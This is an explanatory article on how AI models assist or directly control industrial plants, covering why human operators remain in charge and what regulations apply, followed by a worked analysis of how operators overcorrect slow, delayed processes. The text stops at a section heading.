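# Human supervision of AI-informed plant control and the errors of operator intuition

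## How a plant is controlled and where AI and the operator come in

In AI-informed plant control, a model trained on data helps run an industrial plant, such as a refinery, power station or waterworks. The model supplies forecasts, diagnoses or recommended settings, and either a person or the control system acts on them. Automatic controllers have run most of these plants for decades. An operator in the control room watches the plant, answers alarms and changes settings.

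Plants keep a human operator partly because the law often requires one and partly because automatic control still fails in ways that need a person. Operators also make mistakes, some of which follow a pattern. A forecast from a learned model can correct these mistakes only if the operator can tell how far to trust it. To help with this, the forecast can include a prediction interval, a range stated to contain the future measurement with a given probability.

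### The layers of control

The lowest level of control in any plant consists of sensors, which measure temperatures, flows, pressures and concentrations, and actuators, mostly valves, pumps and blowers, which change the process. In *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) drew on visits to refineries and chemical plants. They wrote that the refinery unit that cracks heavy oil into gasoline has about a thousand readable sensor points and a few hundred points that the control system can adjust.

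A feedback controller connects a sensor to an actuator, such as a valve, and holds the measured quantity at a chosen value, the setpoint. The most common type, the PID controller, moves the valve based on the current gap between the measurement and the setpoint, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. A refinery runs thousands of these loops on one plant-wide computer system.

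Each loop rests on an assumption about the rest of the plant. In the cracking unit, one controller opens a valve to admit more hot catalyst whenever the temperature drops, which is the right response as long as the air supply stays constant. Krebsbach and Musliner studied an upset (a departure from normal operation that the ordinary controllers do not correct by themselves) in which a blower failed and the unit lost half its combustion air. The temperature dropped for lack of air, and the controller added catalyst, which lowered the temperature further. Operators had to understand the controller as well as the plant to carry out the official procedure, which was to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that the controller would stop adding catalyst.

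Many plants have model predictive control above the single loops. This software contains a mathematical model of how several inputs affect several outputs. It predicts how the plant would behave over the next minutes or hours under different sequences of moves, and picks the cheapest one that keeps every quantity within its limits. It then makes only the first move, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. The moves are usually new setpoints for the PID controllers below.

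The cheapest operating point tends to lie close to a limit, which leaves very little margin for the operator who takes over when something breaks. Krebsbach and Musliner found that refinery staff typically switched the optimising software off altogether in an abnormal situation, because it offered no way of sharing the work.

The operator works from displays of measured values and from alarms, which sound when a value crosses a limit or changes too fast. In the refineries in that study, the operator could change a setpoint, position a valve by hand, or turn a module of the optimising software on or off. A minor incident set off dozens of alarms, and a major one set off hundreds within seconds. Between incidents, the operator may have hardly anything to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility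 and very little to do".

The safety instrumented system is separate from all of this, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Its sole function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, for instance by cutting the fuel to a furnace. Engineers keep it separate so that a fault in the ordinary control system or a bad decision by the operator does not disable it. This separation also protects the plant from a bad recommendation by an AI model, but only where somebody has foreseen the hazard and set a limit for it.

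### What AI adds

Learned models are now used at nearly all of these layers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from several countries, sorts the uses by layer. Predictive models are typically used close to the process, and large language models in the business offices, possibly on data exported from the plant.

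At the level closest to the sensors, a model called a soft sensor can estimate a quantity that no instrument measures directly, or that only a laboratory can measure, with a delay of hours. A standard example is a model that continuously infers the composition of a product inside a distillation column from temperatures and pressures.

Forecasts extend the estimate into the future. *Performance improvement of wastewater treatment processes by application of machine learning* describes a controller, piloted by Singapore's national water agency PUB, that predicts the load arriving at a treatment plant and corrects itself with the ammonium measured in the outflow. Fault diagnosis uses the same kind of data to detect problems. *Adaptive data-derived anomaly detection in the activated sludge process* (Haimi, Mulas and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that looks for anomalies in real time at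 Finland's largest municipal wastewater plant. The plant had plenty of instruments but could not fully use them for control, in part because the measurements were sometimes poor. Everything computed from the measurements depends on catching such faults, because a forecast based on a faulty sensor is wrong from the start.

A model can also recommend a setting. Koskinen, Heikkilä and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Process Control*, followed the design of a predictive service for the wastewater plant of a cardboard factory. The service gives operators an overview of the process and suggests doses of the treatment chemicals. From interviews with the operators, Koskinen and colleagues concluded that the technology had potential but needed to include more of the operators' knowledge.

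Finally, the software can write the setpoint itself, with nobody confirming it.

### Advisory and closed-loop mode

In advisory mode, the AI recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. In closed-loop mode, the AI changes setpoints itself while a person supervises. Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly for any feedback control, including an ordinary PID controller with no AI, but here it means only that the AI, rather than a person, changes the setpoints.

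An operator is *in the loop* when an action needs their decision, as in advisory mode, and *on the loop* when they watch and can step in, as in closed-loop mode. One plant can have both at once. For example, software may adjust a flow every few minutes on its own but need the operator's approval to shut down a pump.

Google has used AI both to advise the operators of its data centres' cooling systems and to control those systems directly. From 2016 a learned model recommended settings, which the operators vetted and carried out. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that the operators said they had learned some new practices from the model, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether the savings were possible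 without the manual work. In 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly.

Every five minutes that system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and selects the best of the remaining actions that satisfy safety constraints defined by the operators. The control system on site checks the selected actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older rules take over.

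More automation did not immediately bring larger savings. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an ai* (2018) put the savings in advisory mode at around 40 percent of the cooling systems' energy. Gamble and Gao reported that direct control saved 12 percent at launch and later about 30 percent. The baselines may differ, so the comparison is rough. One documented reason for a lower figure is that Google deliberately confined the autonomous system to a narrower operating range.

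### Levels and stages of automation

The words "advisory" and "closed-loop" mark two regions on a longer scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. In the wording that later became usual they run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
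2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it.
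10. The computer acts with no part left for the person.

Advisory mode covers levels 2 to 5. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal because, if the operator is busy elsewhere, nothing happens at level 5 but the action goes ahead at level 6.

A single number cannot fully describe a system's automation, because the system may collect and interpret data entirely by itself and still leave every decision to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

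The Google system fits this grid well, and so does a distillation column at a chemical plant of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. Existing controllers could not manage the column, so experienced staff had adjusted its valves by hand. Yokogawa (2023), which supplies the control software, reported that a reinforcement-learning controller (one that learns by trial which actions score highest) ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 and, after a maintenance stop, for most of a year. ENEOS Materials then adopted it permanently.

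| Stage | Google cooling, advisory | Google cooling, closed-loop | ENEOS Materials column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysing it | AI | AI | AI |
| Deciding | AI recommends, operators decide | AI, within limits that operators define | AI |
| Acting | Operators | Local control system, after its own check | AI, in place of manual inputs |

Google's advisory system is at level 4 for decisions, and its analysis was already fully automatic. Only the entries in the lower half of the table changed in 2018. The closed-loop systems are at level 7 or above. Their exact level depends on how much information the operator gets from the displays, which is not clear from either company's account.

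Yokogawa, the supplier, claims that its product cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control of the column and kept quality stable through summer and winter. Yokogawa (2025) later reported a larger installation at a Saudi Aramco gas plant, where several AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases. The company trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. Early results include 10 to 15 percent less steam use and significantly less manual intervention, but the detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced them.

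The levels describe only who does what. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the 1978 scale was meant to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, but it was never intended to. More seriously, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher's criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The grid can therefore show where a system falls, but predicting how people will perform there requires experiments.

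### A wastewater plant as an example

This example uses a town's wastewater plant and invented numbers. Sewage contains ammonium, which is toxic to fish. In a large tank, bacteria turn the ammonium into nitrate. They need oxygen to do this, so blowers push air through the water. More air lowers the ammonium at the outlet but raises the electricity bill. By law, ammonium at the outlet must stay under 4.0 mg/L.

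The operator may change the air supply once an hour, and an automatic controller holds it at the value entered. Because the water takes time to pass through the plant, a change in the air supply affects the water at the outlet three hours later. A learned model forecasts outlet ammonium three hours ahead, assuming the air supply stays the same. The plant runs in advisory mode, in which the software acquires and analyses the information and the operator decides. The plant has no safety instrumented system for the ammonium limit.

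Suppose that at 10:00 the outlet sensor reads 3.1 mg/L and the forecast for 13:00 is 3.7. The operator can no longer change the readings at 11:00 and 12:00, because they depend on air that went in at 08:00 and 09:00 or earlier. The 13:00 reading is the first that a decision at 10:00 can change, and it is also the one the model forecasts. The operator therefore has to decide at 10:00 whether 3.7 is close enough to 4.0 to justify more air.

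Real plants pose much the same problem with messier numbers. At the Avedøre plant in Denmark, ammonium (measured as nitrogen) ranges from 0.1 to 12 mg/L in normal operation and is the main target for compliance, according to *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026). The simulator in that study helps operators compare plans 12 to 36 hours ahead, and its typical error for ammonium is about 0.8 mg/L. That is accurate enough to tell a good plan from a bad one, which is the simulator's only purpose. But with an error that size, an operator who sees a forecast of 3.7 can't tell whether the outlet will end up above or below 4.0. A forecast only three hours ahead should be more accurate, but the operator needs to know by how much.

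### Intuition errors, slips and failures

An intuition error is a systematic mistake in quick, experience-based judgement, meaning one that tends to recur in the same direction, in the same kind of situation, and in more than one person. Because the mistake is predictable, designers can make forecasts or displays that counter it.

A slip is an error in carrying out a sound decision. Krebsbach and Musliner describe an operator who meant to open a valve to 9 percent and typed 99. Even if the operator corrects the entry immediately, hundreds of pounds of extra material flow past the valve, and the disturbance can last for hours and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The remedy is a keypad that asks the operator to confirm large changes. Better knowledge of the process would not have helped, since the operator already knew the correct setting.

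The blower problem in the cracking unit was an equipment failure, and the controller made it worse because it relied on a built-in assumption that no longer held. A procedure can also be missing, out of date or wrong, and an operator who gets into trouble by faithfully following a faulty procedure has not misjudged anything.

In another case from the same refineries, a written procedure required the operator to close a valve in small steps over half an hour. The operator found this tedious, reasoned that the valve would end up closed either way, and closed it in two large steps a few minutes apart. The plant took hours to settle. The operator misunderstood the process, believing that only the valve's final position mattered and not how fast it closed. The operator carried out the action as intended, and neither the valve nor the procedure was faulty. Krebsbach and Musliner put part of the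 blame on hubris and part on procedures that give no reasons, and skipping a required step also breaks the rules, so this was not purely an intuition error. But the belief that the shortcut was harmless was one. That belief could easily persist, because the operator might never connect the disturbance with the shortcut, and the trainer who recorded such mistakes said that he would not raise them with the person concerned.

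At the wastewater plant, an operator who means to raise the air supply by 5 percent but types 50 has made a slip. An ammonium sensor that has drifted and reads 1 mg/L too low is an equipment failure. An operator who adds air at 10:00, sees no improvement at 11:00 and concludes that the increase was too small has made an intuition error, because no change made at 10:00 could have shown results by 11:00.

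An operator's judgement counts as an error if it went against what the operator could have known at the time, regardless of the outcome. Ammonium may exceed the 4.0 mg/L limit after a sensible decision because of a storm that nobody could have foreseen, and it may stay below the limit after a foolish one.

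## Why people are still in charge of plants

Operators make predictable mistakes, and according to the supplier, a learned controller at ENEOS Materials used less steam than the people who had set the valves by hand. The case for keeping people in charge therefore needs more than their skill at running the plant on an ordinary day. It rests on five separate arguments, about unusual situations, proof of safety, responsibility, unrecorded knowledge and cyber attack. Progress in AI could defeat one of these arguments without affecting another.

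### Situations missing from the data

A model learns from past records, which contain few dangerous conditions because plants are run to avoid them. Years of data may include thousands of ordinary hours and only two or three serious upsets. The model therefore has the least data on the conditions in which a mistake would do the most harm.

Suppose the wastewater plant ran in closed-loop mode and a factory upstream released a solvent that killed the bacteria in the tank. In all the controller's training data, more air had meant less ammonium. As ammonium rose, the controller would keep adding more air, even though no bacteria were left to use it. An operator who knows why adding air normally lowers ammonium could work out that it no longer does, divert the inflow to a storage basin and call the factory.

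But most of these situations are new to operators too. An operator who spends a career in one control room sees fewer upsets than the pooled records of fifty plants contain. Engineers can also train a controller on a simulator, as Yokogawa did for the Saudi gas plant, and include failures that have never happened. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge objected more generally that automation leaves people with the tasks they are least suited to.

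Defenders of human operators reply that a person can reason from causes without having seen the case before, whereas a simulator contains only the failures its builders imagined. Only experiments can show how well operators reason this way under pressure. The reply is strongest against a controller trained on one plant's sensor readings, and would be weaker against software that could itself reason about solvents and bacteria.

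### Proving a learned controller safe

An engineer can use a process model to calculate how much the process can change before a PID loop controlling it becomes unstable. Simple safety logic is even easier to check because a tester can try every combination of inputs. Ten on-off inputs have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. A neural network that reads 40 sensors has 10^40 possible inputs even if each sensor has only ten distinguishable levels.

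No tester can try more than a tiny fraction of a neural network's possible inputs, and testing has to start again when somebody retrains the network. Formal verification can prove some properties of a network without trying every input, but a proof about the plant's behaviour also depends on a model of the plant, which may be wrong. Operation without trouble is also weak evidence of safety, since 35 trouble-free days cannot show that trouble occurs less than once in ten years.

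Regulators want this kind of evidence. Caroline Carusone is chief AI officer of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, she said the agency needs to understand what an applicant's or licensee's AI does and how it could fail.

However, engineers may not need to prove the learned part safe if a simpler device, which they can check thoroughly, can overrule it. The local control system does this in Google's data centres. Nobody proves an operator safe either, since an examination tests a sample of situations, just as a test of a network does.

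A protective layer works only for hazards that have a known limit and a known safe state. Cutting the fuel makes a furnace safe, but the wastewater plant has no equivalent switch for lowering ammonium, and its water takes three hours to respond. Many costly problems also occur well within the safety limits, such as the disturbance at the refinery when an operator closed a valve too fast. An owner may accept that risk without proof because the losses are mostly financial. The demand for proof is therefore hardest to meet where failures are severe and nobody can list them all in advance.

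### Someone who answers for the outcome

Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, uses AI daily, and it helps his team draft safety documents for reactors. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), he says AI may do 70 to 90 percent of the work, but the expert has to examine the result: "Ultimately, you are responsible."

Harter was talking about documents, but the same argument applies to plant control. A regulator can withdraw a person's licence, a court can punish them, and they can explain the decision to the people it harmed. None of this makes sense for software. If somebody has to answer for what a plant does, it has to be a person or an organisation of people.

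Whoever is accountable for a plant does not have to sit in the control room. A company can be accountable for a learned controller, as it is for a boiler. It is also unfair to keep an operator mainly to take the blame, because responsibility requires some knowledge of what is happening and some power to change it. An operator who has thirty seconds to approve a recommendation, and no way to check it, has little control over the outcome.

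The argument therefore supports having an accountable person with real authority, but it does not establish how directly that person must control the equipment. Better AI hardly affects the argument. Even a perfect ammonium forecast would not determine how much the town should spend on electricity to keep a wider margin below the limit. Someone with the authority to spend the town's money has to choose that margin, even if software then makes every adjustment.

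### Knowledge that no sensor records

Operators know things that never reach the plant's database. They hear a pump running rough, remember that a colleague cleaned a sensor yesterday, or know that a factory upstream empties its tanks on Fridays. Koskinen and colleagues' interviews at the cardboard factory support this. If a model lacks such facts, an operator can correct a recommendation that looks sensible on the recorded data alone.

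But this is partly a gap in the instruments, which owners can narrow. They can install a microphone to pick up the sound of the rough pump, and give the model the maintenance log, which records that the sensor was cleaned. Koskinen and colleagues also assume in their conclusion that designers can build some of the operators' knowledge into the service.

Operators are also moving away from the equipment. Stylianos Chatzidakis, associate director of Purdue University's research reactor, imagines staff monitoring several small reactors at once from a control room hundreds or thousands of miles away, according to the university's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*. Those staff would not hear the pump, so the argument is a good reason to have people walking around a plant but a much weaker one for having a person at a distant screen.

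### Resistance to cyber attack

An attacker who falsifies a controller's readings can make it cause damage while it is working as designed. Remote operation adds network connections, which give attackers more ways to reach the controller. The argument for keeping an operator is that a person may notice that the readings are inconsistent and switch to manual control.

Operators often see the same false readings. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while replaying normal values so that staff saw nothing wrong. Attackers also deceive people directly, for instance to obtain a password. Software can help detect attacks. Tomorrow's World Today reported in *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing* that the Purdue team used data from its reactor to show that AI models can detect abnormal security events.

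Protection depends mainly on equipment that an attacker cannot reach through the same network, such as a gauge on the pipe, a shutdown system with its own sensors or a valve that somebody can turn by hand. Better AI does not remove this need, because an attacker who controls a model's inputs can make even a good model produce wrong outputs. A separate check can be automatic, but a person who can walk to the valve is one of the few checks with no network connection to the controller.

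### What the rules require

US nuclear law is unusually explicit in requiring human operators. Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, which covers existing reactors, bars the owner from letting anyone manipulate the controls except licensed operators, licensed senior operators and supervised trainees. It also requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating.

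The Code of Federal Regulations defines "controls" narrowly, as apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. The licensing rule therefore does not cover software that searches maintenance records. It restricts which people may operate the controls, but does not by itself determine what an automatic controller may do.

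In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, an alternative set of rules for new reactors. It also requires operators to be licensed (Code of Federal Regulations, *Operator license requirements*, 2026). But it divides plants into "interaction-dependent-mitigation" and "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities (Code of Federal Regulations, *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, 2026). The difference is whether the plant depends on operators' actions to limit the effects of an accident.

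Self-reliant plants may use generally licensed reactor operators, a new kind of operator. The plant's owner must run their training, examination and proficiency programmes. These operators may handle the controls and direct one another's work, so a self-reliant plant does not need separate senior operators.

Part 53 also covers load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output to match demand in response to outside signals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) permits this if something can immediately refuse a demand that would challenge the plant's safe operation. A licensed operator can do this, but so can an automated control system or an automatic protection system with cautious limits.

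In an emergency, Part 53 lets the owner depart from a licence condition when this is immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is apparent. A senior operator or a generally licensed operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. Once a plant has permanently closed and removed its fuel, a certified fuel handler may give this approval. So although Part 53 relaxes the demand for human attention during routine power changes, a person must still decide whether to depart from the licence.

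The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by its use rather than by type of plant. It treats a system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), override it and stop it.

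These duties do not require a person to approve every action, so a closed-loop system can comply if a competent person monitors it and can intervene. They also apply more narrowly than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests. An energy-saving optimiser is not normally a safety component, which is a part that protects people or equipment. The list covers water supply but does not name wastewater treatment, so the controller in the invented example would probably fall outside it.

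The high-risk duties have not started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products under EU safety law, such as machinery.

CISA and its partner agencies gave more practical detail in their nonbinding joint guidance of December 2025. They recommend that plants keep people responsible for safety, build in a fallback in case the AI fails, and test a system before it is used on live equipment. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in a plant. They also ask owners to consider whether AI is the right tool, since an older method with a known failure record may do the same job.

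### Plants where AI already acts

Despite these arguments and rules, learned controllers already run equipment without a person approving each action. Four cases show how far this has gone.

| Plant | What the system controlled | For how long | What could stop it | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Japan | Valves of one distillation column | 35 days in 2022, then most of a year, then permanently | Unclear | Yokogawa, the supplier |
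| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Some months at the time of the 2018 report | Operators at any time, and the local control system | Google |
| Borouge, Abu Dhabi | Responses to abnormal situations in a petrochemical plant | A live proof of concept, length unclear | Unclear | Honeywell, the supplier, and Borouge |
| Purdue research reactor, Indiana | One auxiliary control rod | Length unclear | The reactor's own safety systems | The laboratory and universities that ran it |

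The Borouge system has the broadest aim. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports the companies' announcement of a control platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Honeywell intends its AI agents to detect abnormal situations early and act on the operator's behalf. The argument from missing data reserves this work for people, so a good record of handling abnormal situations would be stronger evidence against that argument than years of steady running.

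The announcement contains no such record. The head of Honeywell's automation business said the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but Borouge described a proof of concept with the potential to raise efficiency, and said it would do further work to demonstrate that potential. Honeywell also argued that the software would let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. That would help with the shortage of skilled staff, but these operators would also find it harder to notice when the software is wrong.

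The reactor experiment is a much smaller step than the phrase "autonomous nuclear control" suggests. Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, produces about enough power for ten microwave ovens. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) described how staff in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power over a network that connected it to the laboratory's computers and a cloud service in Virginia.

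The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop, which the laboratory did not call AI, and then added a reinforcement-learning model that ran in simulation software. The system calculated movements for one auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could override the system throughout.

*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes the test as a first for the United States. The test shows that the connection and the control loop work on a real reactor in calm conditions. It did not test how the learned model would handle an upset, and did not need to, because the safety controls were there for that.

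Licensed operators are still involved in this research. For a related project to test "semi-autonomous" control on the same reactor, Chatzidakis (2026) lists himself and the reactor supervisor as senior reactor operators and a third team member as a reactor operator.

The four cases provide good evidence that a learned controller can hold a well-understood process steady for long periods, but little evidence about how it would handle rare emergencies. Every result comes from an organisation that built, sold, bought or ran the system, and none is a published comparison of how the AI and experienced operators handled the same upsets.

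### AI in the American reactor fleet

AI has also spread quickly through commercial nuclear plants in the United States, but for a different purpose. In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that AI tools had been offered that year at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and accepted at most of them. The article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), adds that the two main language-model products report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

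One of those products is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA. The company Atomic Canyon (2026) developed it with three industry organisations and made it available to the whole fleet in August. Staff can ask questions in plain language and get answers with citations to the original records. They can also search reports of past events at other plants by meaning instead of by keyword.

Such tools are attractive in an industry with so much paperwork. Diablo Canyon, a Californian plant, adopted an earlier Atomic Canyon tool. A manager there said that staff probably spent 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). She called the tool a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker".

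Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, has become firmer in ruling out AI control of nuclear plants. In 2025 he told CalMatters that he did not want AI running his nuclear plant "right now", as The Markup reported, which left open the possibility of later use. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese account of the IEEE Spectrum article, reports that by October 2026 he was saying AI would not make operating decisions in the short or long term, because of regulation and risk. He also said that people would take part for a very long time. Lauderdale sells document tools to cautious customers, so he has a commercial reason to offer this reassurance.

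Software that has no access to the controls can still influence operators' decisions. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting function to guide staff through technical questions, and planned to pilot it later in 2026. If the guidance omits a relevant past failure, a licensed operator may take the wrong action. The licensing rule ensures that a qualified person acts, but it does not ensure that the person has good information.

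Some people want much more automation. 404 Media reported that a US Energy Department official, in a presentation on AI for nuclear energy, estimated that people would need to intervene less than five percent of the time in normal operation. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, called this a move away from keeping humans in the loop. She was especially worried about combining reduced human intervention with AI-generated safety analyses, which would mean using the same kind of technology to help run the plant and to help argue that it is safe.

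Plants also face pressure from costs and retirements. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal report on a tool that would help operators run nuclear plants. No commercial plant had adopted it yet. An engineer quoted there hoped that a plant would not have to replace everyone who retired if a machine took over some lower-level work. A plant that did this could officially keep a human in charge while giving each remaining person more to supervise.

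### How long the arguments can last

The arguments from missing data and from proof rest mostly on the limits of present technology. The missing-data argument would be much weaker if software handled unfamiliar upsets better than experienced crews in tests that its supplier did not design. Better verification, or a protective layer that covers every serious hazard, would greatly weaken the argument from proof. The argument from unrecorded knowledge weakens as plants add sensors and keep good logs, although people will always know some things before they are recorded in a database.

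Even with a much better AI, a plant would still need someone accountable for it and a check that an attacker cannot reach through the same network. Neither need necessarily requires an operator at a screen. A company could meet both with a manager who sets the limits and has the authority to stop the system, independent shutdown equipment, and staff who can reach the valves. People would still be in charge, but far fewer of them would be operators as the job exists today.

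How long "the foreseeable future" lasts therefore depends on the plant. At Google, data-centre cooling stopped requiring a person to approve each action in 2018. Operators there still set the limits and can take over. A failure mostly threatens equipment and service.

Refineries and chemical plants will probably hand control to AI one unit at a time. A single column with a steady task and a separate safety system is a good candidate now, as ENEOS Materials shows. Before handing over a whole control room, including its emergencies, an owner should want at least a few years of independently reported results from projects like Borouge's.

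Waterworks and wastewater plants have slow processes and often modest equipment, so software could take over many routine adjustments without much technical difficulty. At the invented plant, the main obstacles are the lack of any automatic protection for the ammonium limit and the uncertain accuracy of the forecast. People will stay in charge there until the utility solves both problems and is willing to take responsibility for the result.

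People will stay in charge of existing US reactors at least as long as section 50.54 stands, whatever AI can do. New reactors under Part 53 may need fewer people at the controls, and Chatzidakis' remote control rooms would spread those people over several reactors. But a licensed person would still have to approve an emergency departure from the rules and understand the plant well enough to do so.

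## How intuition misjudges slow and delayed processes

Operators who control a process by intuition mostly react to the latest reading. If ammonium at the outlet is high, they add air, and if it is still high an hour later, they add more. This works when the process responds immediately and the readings are steady. But many plant processes respond after a delay and give noisy readings, and reacting this way to them can be worse than leaving the controls alone.

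### Correcting random variation

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to show what happens when people correct random errors. Someone hangs the funnel directly over a mark on a table and drops marbles through it, and the marbles land scattered around the mark. The person then tries to improve the aim by moving the funnel after every drop. If a marble lands two centimetres to the left of the mark, they move the funnel two centimetres to the right. The marbles now scatter more widely, because the aim was right from the start and each move carries one drop's random error into the next.

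A short calculation gives the size of the damage. Let y be the deviation of a reading from its target. It consists of a part s that comes from the control setting and a random part e, which has variance σ² and is independent from one step to the next. The operator corrects a fraction k of each deviation, and the effect is visible one step later:

y(t) = s(t) + e(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) − k·y(t) = (1−k)·s(t) − k·e(t)

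After many steps the variance of s settles at a constant value V. The two terms on the right are independent, so their variances add, and V = (1−k)²V + k²σ². Solving for V gives kσ²/(2−k). The variance of the readings is V + σ², which simplifies to

2σ²/(2−k).

If the operator never corrects (k = 0), the variance is σ², that of the process itself. Correcting half of each deviation raises the variance by a third, and correcting all of it doubles the variance, which makes the typical deviation about 41 percent larger.

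The calculation assumes that the process stays centred on its target. Real processes drift, for instance because the sewage gets stronger or a filter clogs. If the underlying level also takes a small random step each hour, with variance q, the same method gives a variance of (2kσ² + q)/(k(2−k)). When q is a tenth of σ², correcting about 27 percent of each deviation gives the lowest variance, 1.37σ². Full correction gives 2.1σ², and with no correction the deviations grow without limit.

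Some correction is right whenever there is real drift, but the best amount depends on how much of the variation is drift and how much is noise, which the operator cannot determine from a single reading.

### Correcting before the last change has arrived

Delay makes full correction much more harmful. Suppose m steps pass between a reading and the effect of the correction based on it. Leaving out the random part, each new deviation x equals the previous one minus the correction ordered m steps earlier:

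x(t+m) = x(t+m−1) − k·x(t)

The deviation dies out only if k is below 2·sin(π/(4m−2)). At this limit, the level oscillates with constant amplitude. If the oscillation advances by an angle θ at each step, the change from one step to the next is also a wave, with 2·sin(θ/2) times the amplitude. The corrections must produce this change, so k = 2·sin(θ/2). They must also match its timing despite the delay of m steps, which requires θ = π/(2m−1). Substituting this θ into the formula for k gives the limit.

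With a delay of one step, the limit is 2, so even full correction is stable. With two steps, the limit is 1, and full correction produces a swing that never dies out. With three steps it is about 0.62, and with six it is about 0.28.

The wastewater plant in the invented example has m = 3, since the operator acts once an hour and the outlet responds three hours later. Suppose the operator aims for 3.0 mg/L and a lasting change in the sewage raises the reading to 3.4. Every hour, the operator changes the air by the amount that would remove the whole deviation on the display.

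| Time | Reading, full correction (mg/L) | Change ordered at that hour (mg/L) | Reading if the operator corrects 30 percent (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| 11:00 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| 12:00 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| 13:00 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 14:00 | 2.6 | +0.4 | 3.2 |
| 15:00 | 2.2 | +0.8 | 3.0 |
| 16:00 | 2.2 | +0.8 | 3.0 |
| 17:00 | 2.6 | +0.4 | 2.9 |
| 18:00 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 2.9 |
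| 19:00 | 4.2 | −1.2 | 2.9 |
| 20:00 | 4.6 | −1.6 | 2.9 |

By noon the operator has ordered reductions totalling 1.2 mg/L to correct a deviation of 0.4 mg/L, having made the second and third corrections before the first took effect. Each swing is about twice as large as the one before, and at 19:00 the plant exceeds its legal limit of 4.0 mg/L. If the operator had done nothing all day, the reading would have stayed at 3.4 mg/L.

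The operator could avoid the swings by correcting only 30 percent each hour, as in the last column. A faster method is to make the full correction once, at 10:00, and then wait until 13:00 to see the result. At 11:00, an accurate forecast for 14:00 already includes the effect of the air added at 10:00, so it shows 3.0 and no further correction is needed. If the forecast is right, an operator who acts on it instead of the current reading does not have to allow for the delay.

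### Swings on a real paper machine

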